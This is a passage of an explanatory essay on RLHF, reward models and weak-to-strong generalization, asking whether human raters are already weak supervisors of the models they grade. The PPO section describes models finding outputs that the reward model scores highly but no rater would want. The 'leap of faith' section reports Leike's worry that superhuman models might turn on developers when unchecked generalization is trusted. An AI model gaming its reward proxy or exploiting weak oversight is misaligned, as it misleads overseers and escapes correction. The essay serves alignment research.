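# Does ordinary RLHF already depend on weak-to-strong generalization?

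## How human ratings train a model, and what weak-to-strong generalization is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. On many tasks the models now do better than the people who judge them. One explanation of why RLHF still works is weak-to-strong generalization, in which a model outperforms the flawed judgments it learned from. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary RLHF already depends on it.

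### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model holds a great deal of knowledge but isn't yet trained to answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B produced the right name, then went on to text about an internet gambling law and a list of calendar eras. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size with further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

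Post-training is all the training that turns the predictor into an assistant or an agent. RLHF is one part of it. Another part uses verifiable rewards, where a unit test or a known answer determines the score instead of a rater's opinion. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) keeps an RLHF stage but uses verifiable rewards for mathematics and competitive programming.

The standard form of RLHF comes from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the pretrained GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI paid people, called raters, to write and grade outputs. The raters first wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts.

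Next, raters ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking uses a rater's time efficiently, because a ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. Asking for comparisons owes much to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between short video clips. They found that in some domains people compare more easily than they score.

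OpenAI then used the rankings to train a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Only differences between these numbers mean anything. The assumption is that a rater prefers output A to output B with probability

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Statisticians call the formula the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings. The gap in reward estimates how likely a rater is to pick one clip over the other, just as the gap in Elo points between two players estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

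Training adjusts the scores until the raters' actual choices look as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the output that the rater chose and $y_l$ the one that the rater turned down, the loss on that comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and training minimizes its average over all comparisons. Say the reward model has A one point ahead of B. If the rater also chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is 1.31, and the next update moves the two scores towards each other.

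This loss trains the reward model to predict which output raters choose, whether or not that output is true, safe or good. How much that matters depends on the kind of mistake raters make. Random errors cancel out. If A is better and raters pick it 70% of the time, erring at random in the rest, the loss is lowest when A's score is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, above B's. With enough such ratings on similar pairs, the reward model ranks A first even though 30% of the labels were wrong. The error is systematic if A is better but 70% of raters pick B because it is longer or sounds more confident. The loss is then lowest when B leads by the same 0.85 points, and more ratings of the same kind only reinforce the wrong order.

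InstructGPT is a likely example of this. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model learned to score hedged answers higher.

In the last step the assistant practises against the reward model. It gets a prompt and writes an output, the reward model scores the output, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The quantity to maximize, on average, is

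$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to output $y$, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the model that had learned only from demonstrations, and $\beta$ is a constant. The second term is a penalty for drift. An output that the model now writes ten times as readily as the starting model did costs it 2.3 times $\beta$. The penalty is there because the reward model is a stand-in for the raters, and a model under enough pressure finds outputs that the stand-in scores highly and that no rater would want. (Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, to repair losses on standard benchmarks.)

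The 31,000 prompts for this step had no human labels. Raters had judged a sample of outputs, and the reward model had to extend their judgments to whatever the assistant wrote afterwards. So RLHF relies on ordinary generalization from rated outputs to unrated ones, however good the raters are. Weak-to-strong generalization is a much stronger claim, because it requires the result to be better than the ratings.

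### What "weaker than the model" can mean

Everyone who argues about this agrees that raters are in some way weaker than the best models, but they do not always mean the same weakness.

A rater may be worse than the model at producing the answer. This weakness is the easiest to show, by giving a person and a model the same exam, and the least damaging to RLHF. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks in which people can recognize the right behaviour without being able to demonstrate it. With about an hour of human feedback, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and the rater only had to recognize one. Jan Leike, who worked on both InstructGPT and weak-to-strong generalization at OpenAI, reports in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that the InstructGPT raters were better at judging answers than at writing them. He estimates that a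 model would need a hundred to a thousand times the pretraining compute to cover this difference, called the evaluation-generation gap. Raters who are weak only at producing answers write second-rate demonstrations for the model to imitate, but their comparisons can still be right.

A rater may also be worse than the model at judging the answer, even with ample time. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code did what the user wanted or whether it was safe to run. If raters are this limited, their labels will contain mistakes however carefully the developer collects them, and a model that turns out well must have been helped by something other than the labels.

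Finally, raters who can judge well may still judge badly under working conditions. Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent three to five seconds on an average comparison, and the researchers fitted their model on the assumption that any given answer had a 10% chance of being random. OpenAI's InstructGPT team had about 40 contractors and, to save money, had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. The contractors could not see what the customer meant to do with the output. OpenAI generally told them to skip items for which they lacked the expertise, but they sometimes judged simple instructions in foreign languages through a translation service. Two raters agreed about 73% of the time.

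That last figure measures how often people agree, which is different from how often they are right. Two people may differ over a poem without either being wrong, and they may also share a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues note that in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the task itself and would remain under better working conditions. Still, a developer who wants to reduce errors made in haste can pay for more time, for specialists, or for several opinions on each pair.

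Whether RLHF counts as weak supervision depends on which of these weaknesses is meant. If a model writes better proofs or programs than its raters, that shows only that the raters are worse at producing them. RLHF is weak supervision only if the raters' judgments, as the reward model receives them, are less accurate than those the model could make itself. If they are, it also matters whether the raters lack understanding or time, because paying them to spend longer would fix only a lack of time.

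### Weak-to-strong generalization

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger model, trained on a weaker supervisor's labels, performs better than that supervisor. Burns and colleagues named the effect and devised a way to measure it using models as both supervisor and student. They trained a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a large pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on the correct labels and used its performance as a ceiling.

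The measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

In an invented example, the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student that learned from it answers 70%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0, and one that reached the ceiling would score 1. PGR depends on the ceiling as well as the student, so with a ceiling of 95%, the same ten-point gain would give a PGR of 0.29.

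It is not obvious that PGR should ever be above zero, because training pushes the student to match the labels, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fitted the labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly. They hope for a better result because training can elicit knowledge the model already has from pretraining. For example, a model that can write complicated code should have some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then doesn't need to teach the task, only to indicate through its labels which task is wanted, and rather poor labels may be enough for that. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's summary of the research, describes the problem as whether the student will generalize according to the supervisor's intent where the labels are incomplete or flawed, or copy the errors. In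 the experiments, students nearly always beat their supervisors, though only by a little on ChatGPT's preference data.

Elicitation is a popular explanation of post-training in general. Lambert supports it with the example of a small open model whose average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its makers redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. But he expects the explanation to hold mainly for light post-training, and to fit the most advanced models less well as developers use more of their computing for reinforcement learning. Poor labels can point a model to what it already knows, but this helps less the more new knowledge the model learns in post-training.

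PGR can't be measured in an ordinary RLHF run, because the ceiling requires correct labels and the developer has only the raters' choices, with nothing better to check them against. Researchers can run the experiment on reward models by training a large one on a small one's preferences, and *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses this arrangement. But when Burns and colleagues did this with ChatGPT's data, they treated the raters' choices as the correct labels, so the humans set the ceiling and the small reward model was the weak supervisor.

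### Easy-to-hard generalization

A neighbouring idea is easy to confuse with this one. Easy-to-hard generalization occurs when a model trained only on tasks that people can label reliably performs well on harder tasks. Burns and colleagues tested it on chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings derived from human attempts at solving them: they trained models on the correct moves for easy puzzles and then set them hard ones. (A fraction called the supervision gap recovered, or SGR, does for such experiments roughly what PGR does for weak-to-strong ones.)

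Weak-to-strong training and easy-to-hard training differ in the labels on hard tasks. A weak supervisor labels hard tasks and gets many of them wrong, so the student has to depart from some of its training labels to succeed. In easy-to-hard training, only the easy tasks are labeled and every label is correct, so the student only has to extend what it learned to harder tasks.

If raters judge easy prompts reliably but not hard ones, a developer who discards their labels on the hard prompts replaces wrong labels with missing ones. OpenAI did something similar by telling raters to skip items beyond their expertise, to the extent that raters knew where their expertise ended. InstructGPT learned to answer questions about code and follow instructions in French even though code and foreign languages made up a tiny part of its fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues found this promising, but they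 hand-picked the prompts they showed and did not measure how often the model succeeded.

### Three views of ordinary RLHF

On one view, raters are already weak supervisors, and RLHF works because models generalize past their mistakes. A second view is that raters are competent at their job, because judging an answer is easier than producing it, so there is not much to generalize past. A third, more pessimistic view is that raters make systematic mistakes, and that a model trained beyond its raters' competence learns those mistakes too. These views differ largely on questions of fact: whether raters judge less accurately than the models they grade, and under what conditions; whether their errors are random or systematic; whether a reward model trained on the errors reproduces them; and how much of post-training still relies on raters.

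## The view that ordinary RLHF is already weak-to-strong training

The case for calling ordinary RLHF weak-to-strong training comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. On some of the tasks in its post-training, the model surpasses its raters.
2. On those tasks, the raters' labels are incomplete or wrong.
3. The trained model still does better than the labels.
4. Therefore the model generalized past the labels.

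This is a reconstruction. Researchers have asserted parts of it in different places, and none of those discussed below asserts the whole.

Models already surpass their raters at some things. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, remarked in the episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that chat models were already superhuman in breadth of knowledge, since hardly anyone could know as many facts as GPT-4. Leike wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that GPT-4 would beat any human at a trivia quiz, though most educated people would beat it at arithmetic, a weakness of that year's models. But raters can look up facts they don't know, so their labels need not be wrong just because the model knows more.

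Incomplete and wrong labels also differ in the same way as easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong training, because the model has to contradict its training data only when the labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues mention both cases when they introduce weak-to-strong generalization, but their main experiments test the harder case, wrong labels.

It is also unclear what "better than the labels" means. A model that writes better than the raters' demonstrations may have learned to do so from perfectly accurate comparisons. A model can also beat individual raters without understanding the subject any better than they do, because pooling their opinions cancels out random errors. If each rater picks the better answer 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three raters is right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 92%. The view is interesting only if the model corrects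 mistakes that the raters share. Burns and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe their weak supervisors' errors as dependent on the example and much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

The view has a modest and a strong version. The modest version holds that models generalize past their raters' mistakes on some tasks, and one clear case would establish it. The strong version holds that post-training would fail if they didn't. Examples alone can't establish the strong version, because it is a claim about what would happen without this generalization. Testing it would require a comparison with a model whose developer had discarded the doubtful ratings. Someone could accept the modest version and reject the strong one if they think that raters judge most prompts correctly and that the model learns to handle the rest from those prompts or from verifiable rewards.

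### What makes a rating wrong

Labels can be wrong only if there is a standard they should meet. The philosophical paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters might have. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. A rating is then wrong if the designers would have decided otherwise, and they are free to overrule it. Raters may instead provide evidence, either about a matter of fact or about what their community believes, and that evidence can be misleading. Or they may have the authority to decide how a system should behave. A representative sample of the population could do this, much as a small legislature would, without claiming to have found the correct answer.

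The idea of weak-to-strong generalization applies when ratings are evidence about facts. If raters approve a program that doesn't work, they are mistaken, and a model could judge the program more accurately. The idea also applies, less obviously, when raters stand in for the designers. Ouyang and colleagues explain that OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers on a labelling task. A model could therefore, in principle, surpass the contractors by predicting the researchers' judgments more accurately.

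Where raters have authority, however, the model cannot be more correct than they are. If a representative panel decides how blunt an assistant should be, a model that "generalizes past" the decision is failing to follow it. Coyne points out that raters who are asked only which output they prefer are not necessarily being asked for evidence about anything, and a good deal of RLHF data has that form. He advises developers to split annotation into separate dimensions and treat each according to the role that raters play in it. The view that ordinary RLHF is already weak-to-strong training needs the same division, because it applies to facts, code and reasoning but has little bearing on tone.

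### Why flawed labels might be enough

In their elicitation argument, Burns and colleagues propose that when labels are wrong, the right answers come from pretraining, and the labels only have to indicate which task people want. A pretrained model could respond to a question by answering it, continuing it as an exam paper, or imitating a forum argument. Even raters who approve many bad answers make it clear that they want an answer.

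Training also rewards the model for matching the supervisor's mistakes, which raises the question of why it doesn't learn those too. Burns and colleagues appeal to salience, meaning how prominently a model represents a task before any finetuning. In a blog post, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI explains that the intended task is already salient to the strong model and so is easy to learn, whereas the weak supervisor's faulty rules of thumb may not be. EleutherAI compares this to a prior in Bayesian statistics, which favours some hypotheses before any data comes in. It also warns that a model could in principle predict its training labels better by learning the supervisor's mistakes too.

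An invented example makes the contest between prior and data concrete. A supervisor labels yes-or-no questions and gets a fifth of them wrong. The student could adopt the rule "give the correct answer", which agrees with 80% of the labels, or the rule "give the supervisor's answer", which agrees with all of them. On average, each label favours copying the supervisor by

$$H(0.2) = -0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}.$$

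Suppose the supervisor's habits are so unfamiliar that the model needs 10,000 more bits to represent them than to represent the correct answers. Copying the supervisor then becomes the better explanation of the labels only after about 14,000 of them. If the errors are purely random, copying never becomes the better explanation, because the errors follow no rule and memorizing them one by one takes as many bits as it saves. But if all the mistakes come from preferring the longer answer, and that habit takes 100 bits to represent, about 140 labels are enough. Training a neural network only roughly resembles this calculation. Still, the example implies that for elicitation to work, the truth must be easier for the model to represent than the raters' mistakes are.

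Burns and colleagues found some direct signs of elicitation. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read an answer off a model's internal activations. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the pretrained models, while finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. When the researchers first finetuned the model on the weak supervisor's labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, accuracy rose to 78%, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to find inside the model. But the probe still needed correct labels, which a developer lacks wherever raters fail. In another test, the researchers put a few weakly labelled examples in the prompt, without any finetuning. For the largest students this worked about as well as finetuning, or better, which suggests that the pretrained models already had much of the knowledge.

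Burns and colleagues think it likely that the pretraining text contained questions similar to their test questions, so the models had in effect seen people answer them. This may make the results look too good. They partly addressed this problem with an experiment in which AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures for models pretrained without any labels. These models did significantly better than AlexNet, so elicitation can work on knowledge that a model never saw demonstrated.

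A reservation more directly relevant to RLHF is that these experiments may make elicitation look easier than it is for an ordinary chat model. Pretraining exposed the student models to many human errors, but gave them no particular reason to learn the kinds of errors that small language models make. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what humans will say, and therefore prone to imitate a human supervisor's errors. They present this as a problem for superhuman models, but RLHF already uses human supervisors to train models pretrained on human text.

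### What OpenAI and Meta reported

The best-known evidence for the view is that InstructGPT can follow instructions in languages and code that were rare in its training. In one published example, a French prompt asks for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Another prompt contains a short program that computes binomial coefficients and asks what one of its lists is for. GPT-3 responded with a multiple-choice quiz. InstructGPT explained the list, though not quite correctly.

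Ouyang and colleagues add that GPT-3 could do such tasks with more careful prompting, and that it answered the question about the program roughly half the time. The ability therefore came from pretraining, and post-training got the model to use it on request, as we would expect from elicitation. The small amount of compute used for reinforcement learning also supports this explanation. Training the largest InstructGPT model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days (a quadrillion operations a second for 60 days), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

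*OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), an account of a talk by Long Ouyang, reports that InstructGPT managed some basic coding tasks although none of the raters were programmers. The article was published by Scale AI, which recruited some of the raters. Ouyang was not sure why this worked, but he suspected that it had to do with the variety of ways OpenAI's customers used the model, which the training data reflected.

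This is reasonable evidence that RLHF generalizes to tasks that raters did not supervise, but much weaker evidence that it overcomes their mistakes. OpenAI told raters to skip items beyond their expertise, so they were more likely to leave a hard coding question unlabelled than to label it wrongly. Ouyang and colleagues also describe the result as good behaviour on inputs that humans "did not directly supervise". InstructGPT also failed to generalize in a case that any rater could have handled. When a prompt asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that few training prompts contained false premises and that the model didn't generalize well to such prompts.

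*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, makes the bolder claim that language models' superior writing, which surpasses human raters on certain tasks, is "fundamentally driven by RLHF". Under the heading "Beyond Human Supervision", the report gives two reasons why imitating raters' written answers was not enough. The model learns the raters' poor answers along with their good ones, and it can't write better than the most skilled of them. The report argues that raters are more consistent when they compare two answers, so the reward model soon learns to give the worst ones low scores. During training, the language model may also produce writing that even the best raters would not have come up with.

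The researchers thus claim that the model surpasses its raters and does better than the raters' demonstrations, but they don't claim that the raters' comparisons were wrong. They compare raters to people who aren't accomplished artists but can still appreciate and criticize art. That explanation favours the rival view that raters are competent judges, though it is a conjecture, introduced with the words "we posit". Their supporting chart shows the worst answers dropping out over successive versions of the model, and one would expect the same chart if the raters had judged everything correctly.

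### Why the dependence might have gone unacknowledged

Explicit statements of the view are hard to find. The closest comes from Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*. They note that current alignment methods rely on human feedback, and ask whether feedback from weaker humans can align a stronger, superhuman model without degrading its capabilities. They call this an instance of the weak-to-strong problem. But they regard it as unknown whether such feedback can work, whereas the view discussed here holds that chat models prove it already does.

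Most writers treat weak supervision as a future problem. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, expect that humans will be able to supervise superhuman models only weakly. BlueDot Impact's introductory explainer, *What is weak to strong generalisation*, says RLHF works now because evaluators can still tell whether a model is behaving well. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes weak-to-strong generalization as a search for techniques that "do better than RLHF" at supervising superior models.

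Burns took the same position in a talk in December 2023, a few days before the paper came out. He said that human supervision was "more or less reliable" for the models people cared about and that RLHF worked astonishingly well. His example was a few lines of simple code that anyone in the audience could check. In his view, humans would become weak supervisors only with future models.

For the models of 2023, this does contradict the strong version of the view. If supervision was reliable enough, post-training did not need weak-to-strong generalization. It does not contradict the modest version, because supervision that is reliable overall can still be wrong on a minority of specialist prompts. Burns also gave no date for the future he described, and models may since have reached it on some tasks. So the view is "unacknowledged" only in the sense that researchers described the change as still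 to come. If the change came gradually, one kind of task at a time, no one would have had to announce it at any particular model release.

More recent remarks support this view only partly. In an April post on X, Leike (2026) wrote of fuzzier alignment problems "where humans can only provide weak supervision". He used the present tense, but he was referring to research problems that automated researchers might one day take on, not to chat models. An essay on OpenAI's website describes generalization as the fundamental challenge of alignment, but it is about whether models will carry the values they learned in training into new situations, including ones where they believe no human is watching. In a footnote to *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike writes that this kind of generalization, from training to deployment, is quite different from generalizing past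 a weak supervisor.

The strong version also fits poorly with the results of Burns and colleagues, who concluded, partly from the small gains on ChatGPT's preference data, that plain RLHF would probably scale badly to superhuman models. If post-training already relied heavily on such a weak effect, assistants should perform well below what their knowledge allows.

### A technique or a property of training

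Part of the disagreement is over what "weak-to-strong generalization" means. *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique*, a January 2025 question on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, notes that the term began as an analogy. Small models supervising large ones stood for humans supervising superhuman AI, and researchers would use this model of the problem to develop methods. But people had come to discuss weak-to-strong generalization as a method itself, alongside scalable oversight, the effort to help people supervise systems they could not judge unaided. According to the post, even the original paper calls it a kind of technique in an appendix, without saying what the technique would look like. In some proposals for combining it with other methods, the term seemed to mean only the hope that a powerful model will generalize well from imperfect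 labels.

One respondent called weak-to-strong generalization a research area and a phenomenon, and said it would become an alignment technique only when someone specified how humans give demonstrations and how the student uses them. They thought the eventual aim should still be to have humans as the weak teachers.

Ansh Radhakrishnan, in a post written with help from three colleagues, leans toward the opposite view. He describes weak-to-strong techniques as ways to make a strong student generalize correctly from a weak teacher's imperfect labels. They are meant to do better than "naively relying on unreliable feedback", perhaps through a simple change to the training objective. By that definition, ordinary RLHF can't be weak-to-strong training, because it is the naive method these techniques are supposed to improve on.

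If "weak-to-strong generalization" names a phenomenon, whether RLHF exhibits it is a question of fact. This usage has the better claim to being the original one. Burns and colleagues named something they saw when they finetuned strong models on weak labels in the simplest way, and only later looked for methods to increase it. The view depends on this reading, since nobody claims that OpenAI used a special technique to train InstructGPT.

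Radhakrishnan's disagreement with the view is smaller than his definition suggests. A footnote to his post, which credits the researcher Roger Grosse, gives two reasons why naive training on a weaker labeller's labels might still work. The labeller might label only a small part of the data, such as the examples they are confident about. Or the underlying structure of the data might be easier for the model to learn than the labeller's biases, which is the condition that elicitation depends on.

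Whether weak-to-strong generalization is a technique or a property of training also matters in practice. A developer who applies a technique knows about it and can compare results with and without it, but a property of training affects the model whether or not anyone has looked for it.

### The leap of faith

Leike has reservations even about using weak-to-strong generalization deliberately. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he writes that developers who apply it to tasks that they can't evaluate and have no correct answers for are to some extent taking a "leap of faith on generalization". They may have plenty of evidence from other tasks, and they may be able to check a few rare cases at great expense, but they mostly have to trust the result. He adds that superhuman models will probably understand when developers are taking this leap, which would make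 it a natural moment for the models to turn on them.

Leike says he is "not a fan" of the leap and suggests uses that avoid it. For example, a developer could train a model by some other method and then check its answers against those of a copy trained on human labels with weak-to-strong techniques. Disagreement would suggest that one of them is wrong.

A listener in Burns's audience raised the same worry, asking how anyone would know whether a model was generalizing as the human labellers intended when there is no test accuracy to check in real use. Burns agreed that there was no obvious answer. He said one possibility was to measure how far the labels determine the way a model generalizes. If several ways of generalizing fit the labels equally well but make very different predictions, nobody should trust the one that training happens to produce.

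If ordinary RLHF is already weak-to-strong training, developers have been taking leaps of this kind without any such precautions. Most of these leaps may have been small so far, because somebody can still check the model's work on many of the tasks where it surpasses an ordinary rater. A specialist can review a diagnosis, and a test suite can run the code, so the developer can pay for a check instead of taking the result on faith. Leike worries about tasks where no expert or test can determine whether the model is right. A developer who has never looked at which ratings the model overrides would have no way of telling when training had reached that point.

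## The view that raters are competent because judging is easier than producing

Ordinary RLHF has not depended on weak-to-strong generalization if raters' judgments were right all along. According to this rival explanation, people can recognize good answers that they couldn't have written, so a model can write better than its raters long before its answers become too hard for them to judge. Until then, the model is learning from adequate labels. Lambert gives a similar idea as a core intuition for why preference data works so well. Telling a good answer from a bad one, he says, is far easier for both people and AI models than writing a good one.

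On this view, models surpass their raters on some tasks, but the raters' labels on those tasks are still correct, or wrong too rarely to matter.

### Teaching what the rater can't do

The clearest example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that Christiano and colleagues trained to do backflips in 2017. The researchers saw no obvious way to write a formula that would reward it for flipping. Instead, they watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. After 900 comparisons, Hopper could flip backwards, land upright and do it again. The researchers never had to work out which forces to apply at its joints. They were also the raters, so the raters in this case knew exactly what they wanted.

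The robot learned the backflip by trial and error. It tried out movements, people's choices determined which ones training reinforced, and its next attempts started from there. The same can happen with text. Suppose a model writes a correct proof in one out of ten attempts, and a rater who could never write the proof always recognizes a correct one. If the model makes 16 attempts, there is a $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%, chance that at least one is correct and the rater can pick it out. Training on these choices makes correct proofs more common. As in the elicitation argument, the proofs come from the model, but here the labels contain no mistakes for the model to generalize past.

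Training on human judgments can even work better than training on a correct score. In the Atari driving game Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars, and an agent that acts at random rarely does. An agent trained on people's choices did better than one trained on the game's own points. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the raters, who tended to reward any progress towards passing a car.

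A reward model trained on the raters' choices need not be able to write good answers in order to recognize them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for reward models that score an output by how much more likely a language model has become to write it since training began. Such a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones even if its probability of writing a correct answer has grown only by a constant factor. For example, suppose training doubles the probability of every correct proof and slightly lowers that of every incorrect one. Every correct proof now scores higher than every incorrect one, but a model that used to write a correct proof once in a million attempts still writes one only about once in 500,000.

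On this account, reward models generalize only from a sample of outputs to others of the same kind. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike notes that InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took about 300,000 episodes, few enough that people could have labelled every one by hand. The reward model saved money but wasn't needed for judgments the raters couldn't make themselves.

### How much easier judging is

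*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* also contains Leike's fullest case that judging is easier than producing. He takes one example from computer science, where finding a route through a large network that visits every point once and returns to the start can be extremely hard, but checking a proposed route is quick. He also gives everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers have to judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working.

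His most specific figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, and four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet two committees that reviewed the same papers in an experiment agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of decisions, and agreement doesn't show that either committee was right.

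Leike's examples are also somewhat selective. Computer scientists define the class NP as problems whose solutions are quick to check, so checking is bound to look easy there. Spectator sports are similarly selected, since people don't watch sports they can't follow. Leike himself gives nutritional supplements as a counterexample. Buyers would need expensive laboratory equipment to test them, and many on the market don't do what their labels promise.

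Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, compared solving with judging by asking 195 Americans to solve three grade-school maths problems each and grade nine worked solutions to other problems. The participants solved 80.8% of the problems. They gave full marks to 83.1% of the sound solutions and marked down 80.3% of the solutions with wrong answers. They also marked down 74.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, but did little better than chance when the flaw was a missing step.

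A given percentage is easier to reach by grading than by solving. Someone who knew no mathematics could get half of the grading decisions right by guessing, averaged over sound and flawed solutions, but would hardly ever guess the answer to a problem. So although these percentages are about equal, people may have been worse at grading than at solving, though grading took significantly less time. Each participant also graded different problems from the ones they solved, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can grade problems they can't solve, which is the ability that matters here.

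The same experiment also supports the competence of raters. Sun and colleagues tested nine AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. Each solved at least 94.7% of the problems, but when a solution had the right answer and flawed reasoning, the models detected the flaw only 25% to 83% of the time. Most did worse than the human participants, although the comparison favours the humans, who saw only the easier problems. The models often solved the problem and approved the solution because the answers matched. In four open models, the researchers took solutions that a model had wrongly approved and replaced its internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one. This changed more than half of the verdicts in each model.

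*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reported a similar pattern for older models. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 was better than people at producing answers but worse at choosing the right one from a list. So a rater can score lower than a model on an exam and still notice errors that the model misses. Newer models are catching up, however. The 25% figure is for OpenAI's o1 and the 83% figure is for Claude Fable 5.

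How much easier judging is than producing probably depends on the task. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish between recognizing a fact, checking a computation and appreciating something beautiful, each of which may be easier than producing the thing being judged. They trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it, and the gap usually closed with more training. When the right answer was changed, the models learned to give the new one but still accepted the old one. If people's memory works similarly, raters have the greatest advantage on material they have half learned, and may approve outdated answers along with current ones.

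(The terminology varies. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), the gap in the title is the share of questions for which at least one of several sampled answers is right, minus the share for which the verifier selects a right one. A large gap in that sense means that judging is going badly.)

### Leike's estimates in compute

Leike estimated the evaluation-generation gap for the InstructGPT raters at a factor of 100 to 1,000 in pretraining compute, in a footnote to *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (December 2023).

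The main text of the post is more cautious. Leike wants to supervise models up to four orders of magnitude beyond human level. He supposes that naive weak-to-strong generalization might provide only one of the four and that easier evaluation should provide at least one or two, which leaves one or two for scalable oversight and other methods. So although the post promotes weak-to-strong generalization, he expects at least as much from the competence of raters.

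Leike calls the figures "mostly illustrative" and the four orders of magnitude a rough guess. He adds that pretraining compute is a poor measure of ability because models and people are good at different things. The footnote concerns general raters and the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent to InstructGPT, so the number could be quite different for specialists or harder prompts. Leike also doesn't explain how his team measured it.

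If the estimate is roughly right, raters can judge models that write better than they do, but only up to a point. If a developer increased effective pretraining compute fivefold every year, its models would go from writing as well as the raters to reaching the limit of the raters' judgment in about three to four years. Raters' competence could therefore explain why RLHF worked for InstructGPT without explaining why it works for a later model.

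In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) said, "Right now humans are not actually weak supervisors," since people who look at responses from ChatGPT or Claude can usually tell whether they are good. He expected this to change as models became smarter than their raters. His earlier talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, shows this change in a graph. The difficulty of the tasks that AI can do rises over time, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not, and RLHF starts to fail around the point where the two lines cross.

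### Averaging out random errors

Raters don't have to be right every time for their labels to be adequate, because random errors cancel out. Take five raters who each pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least three of them are right is

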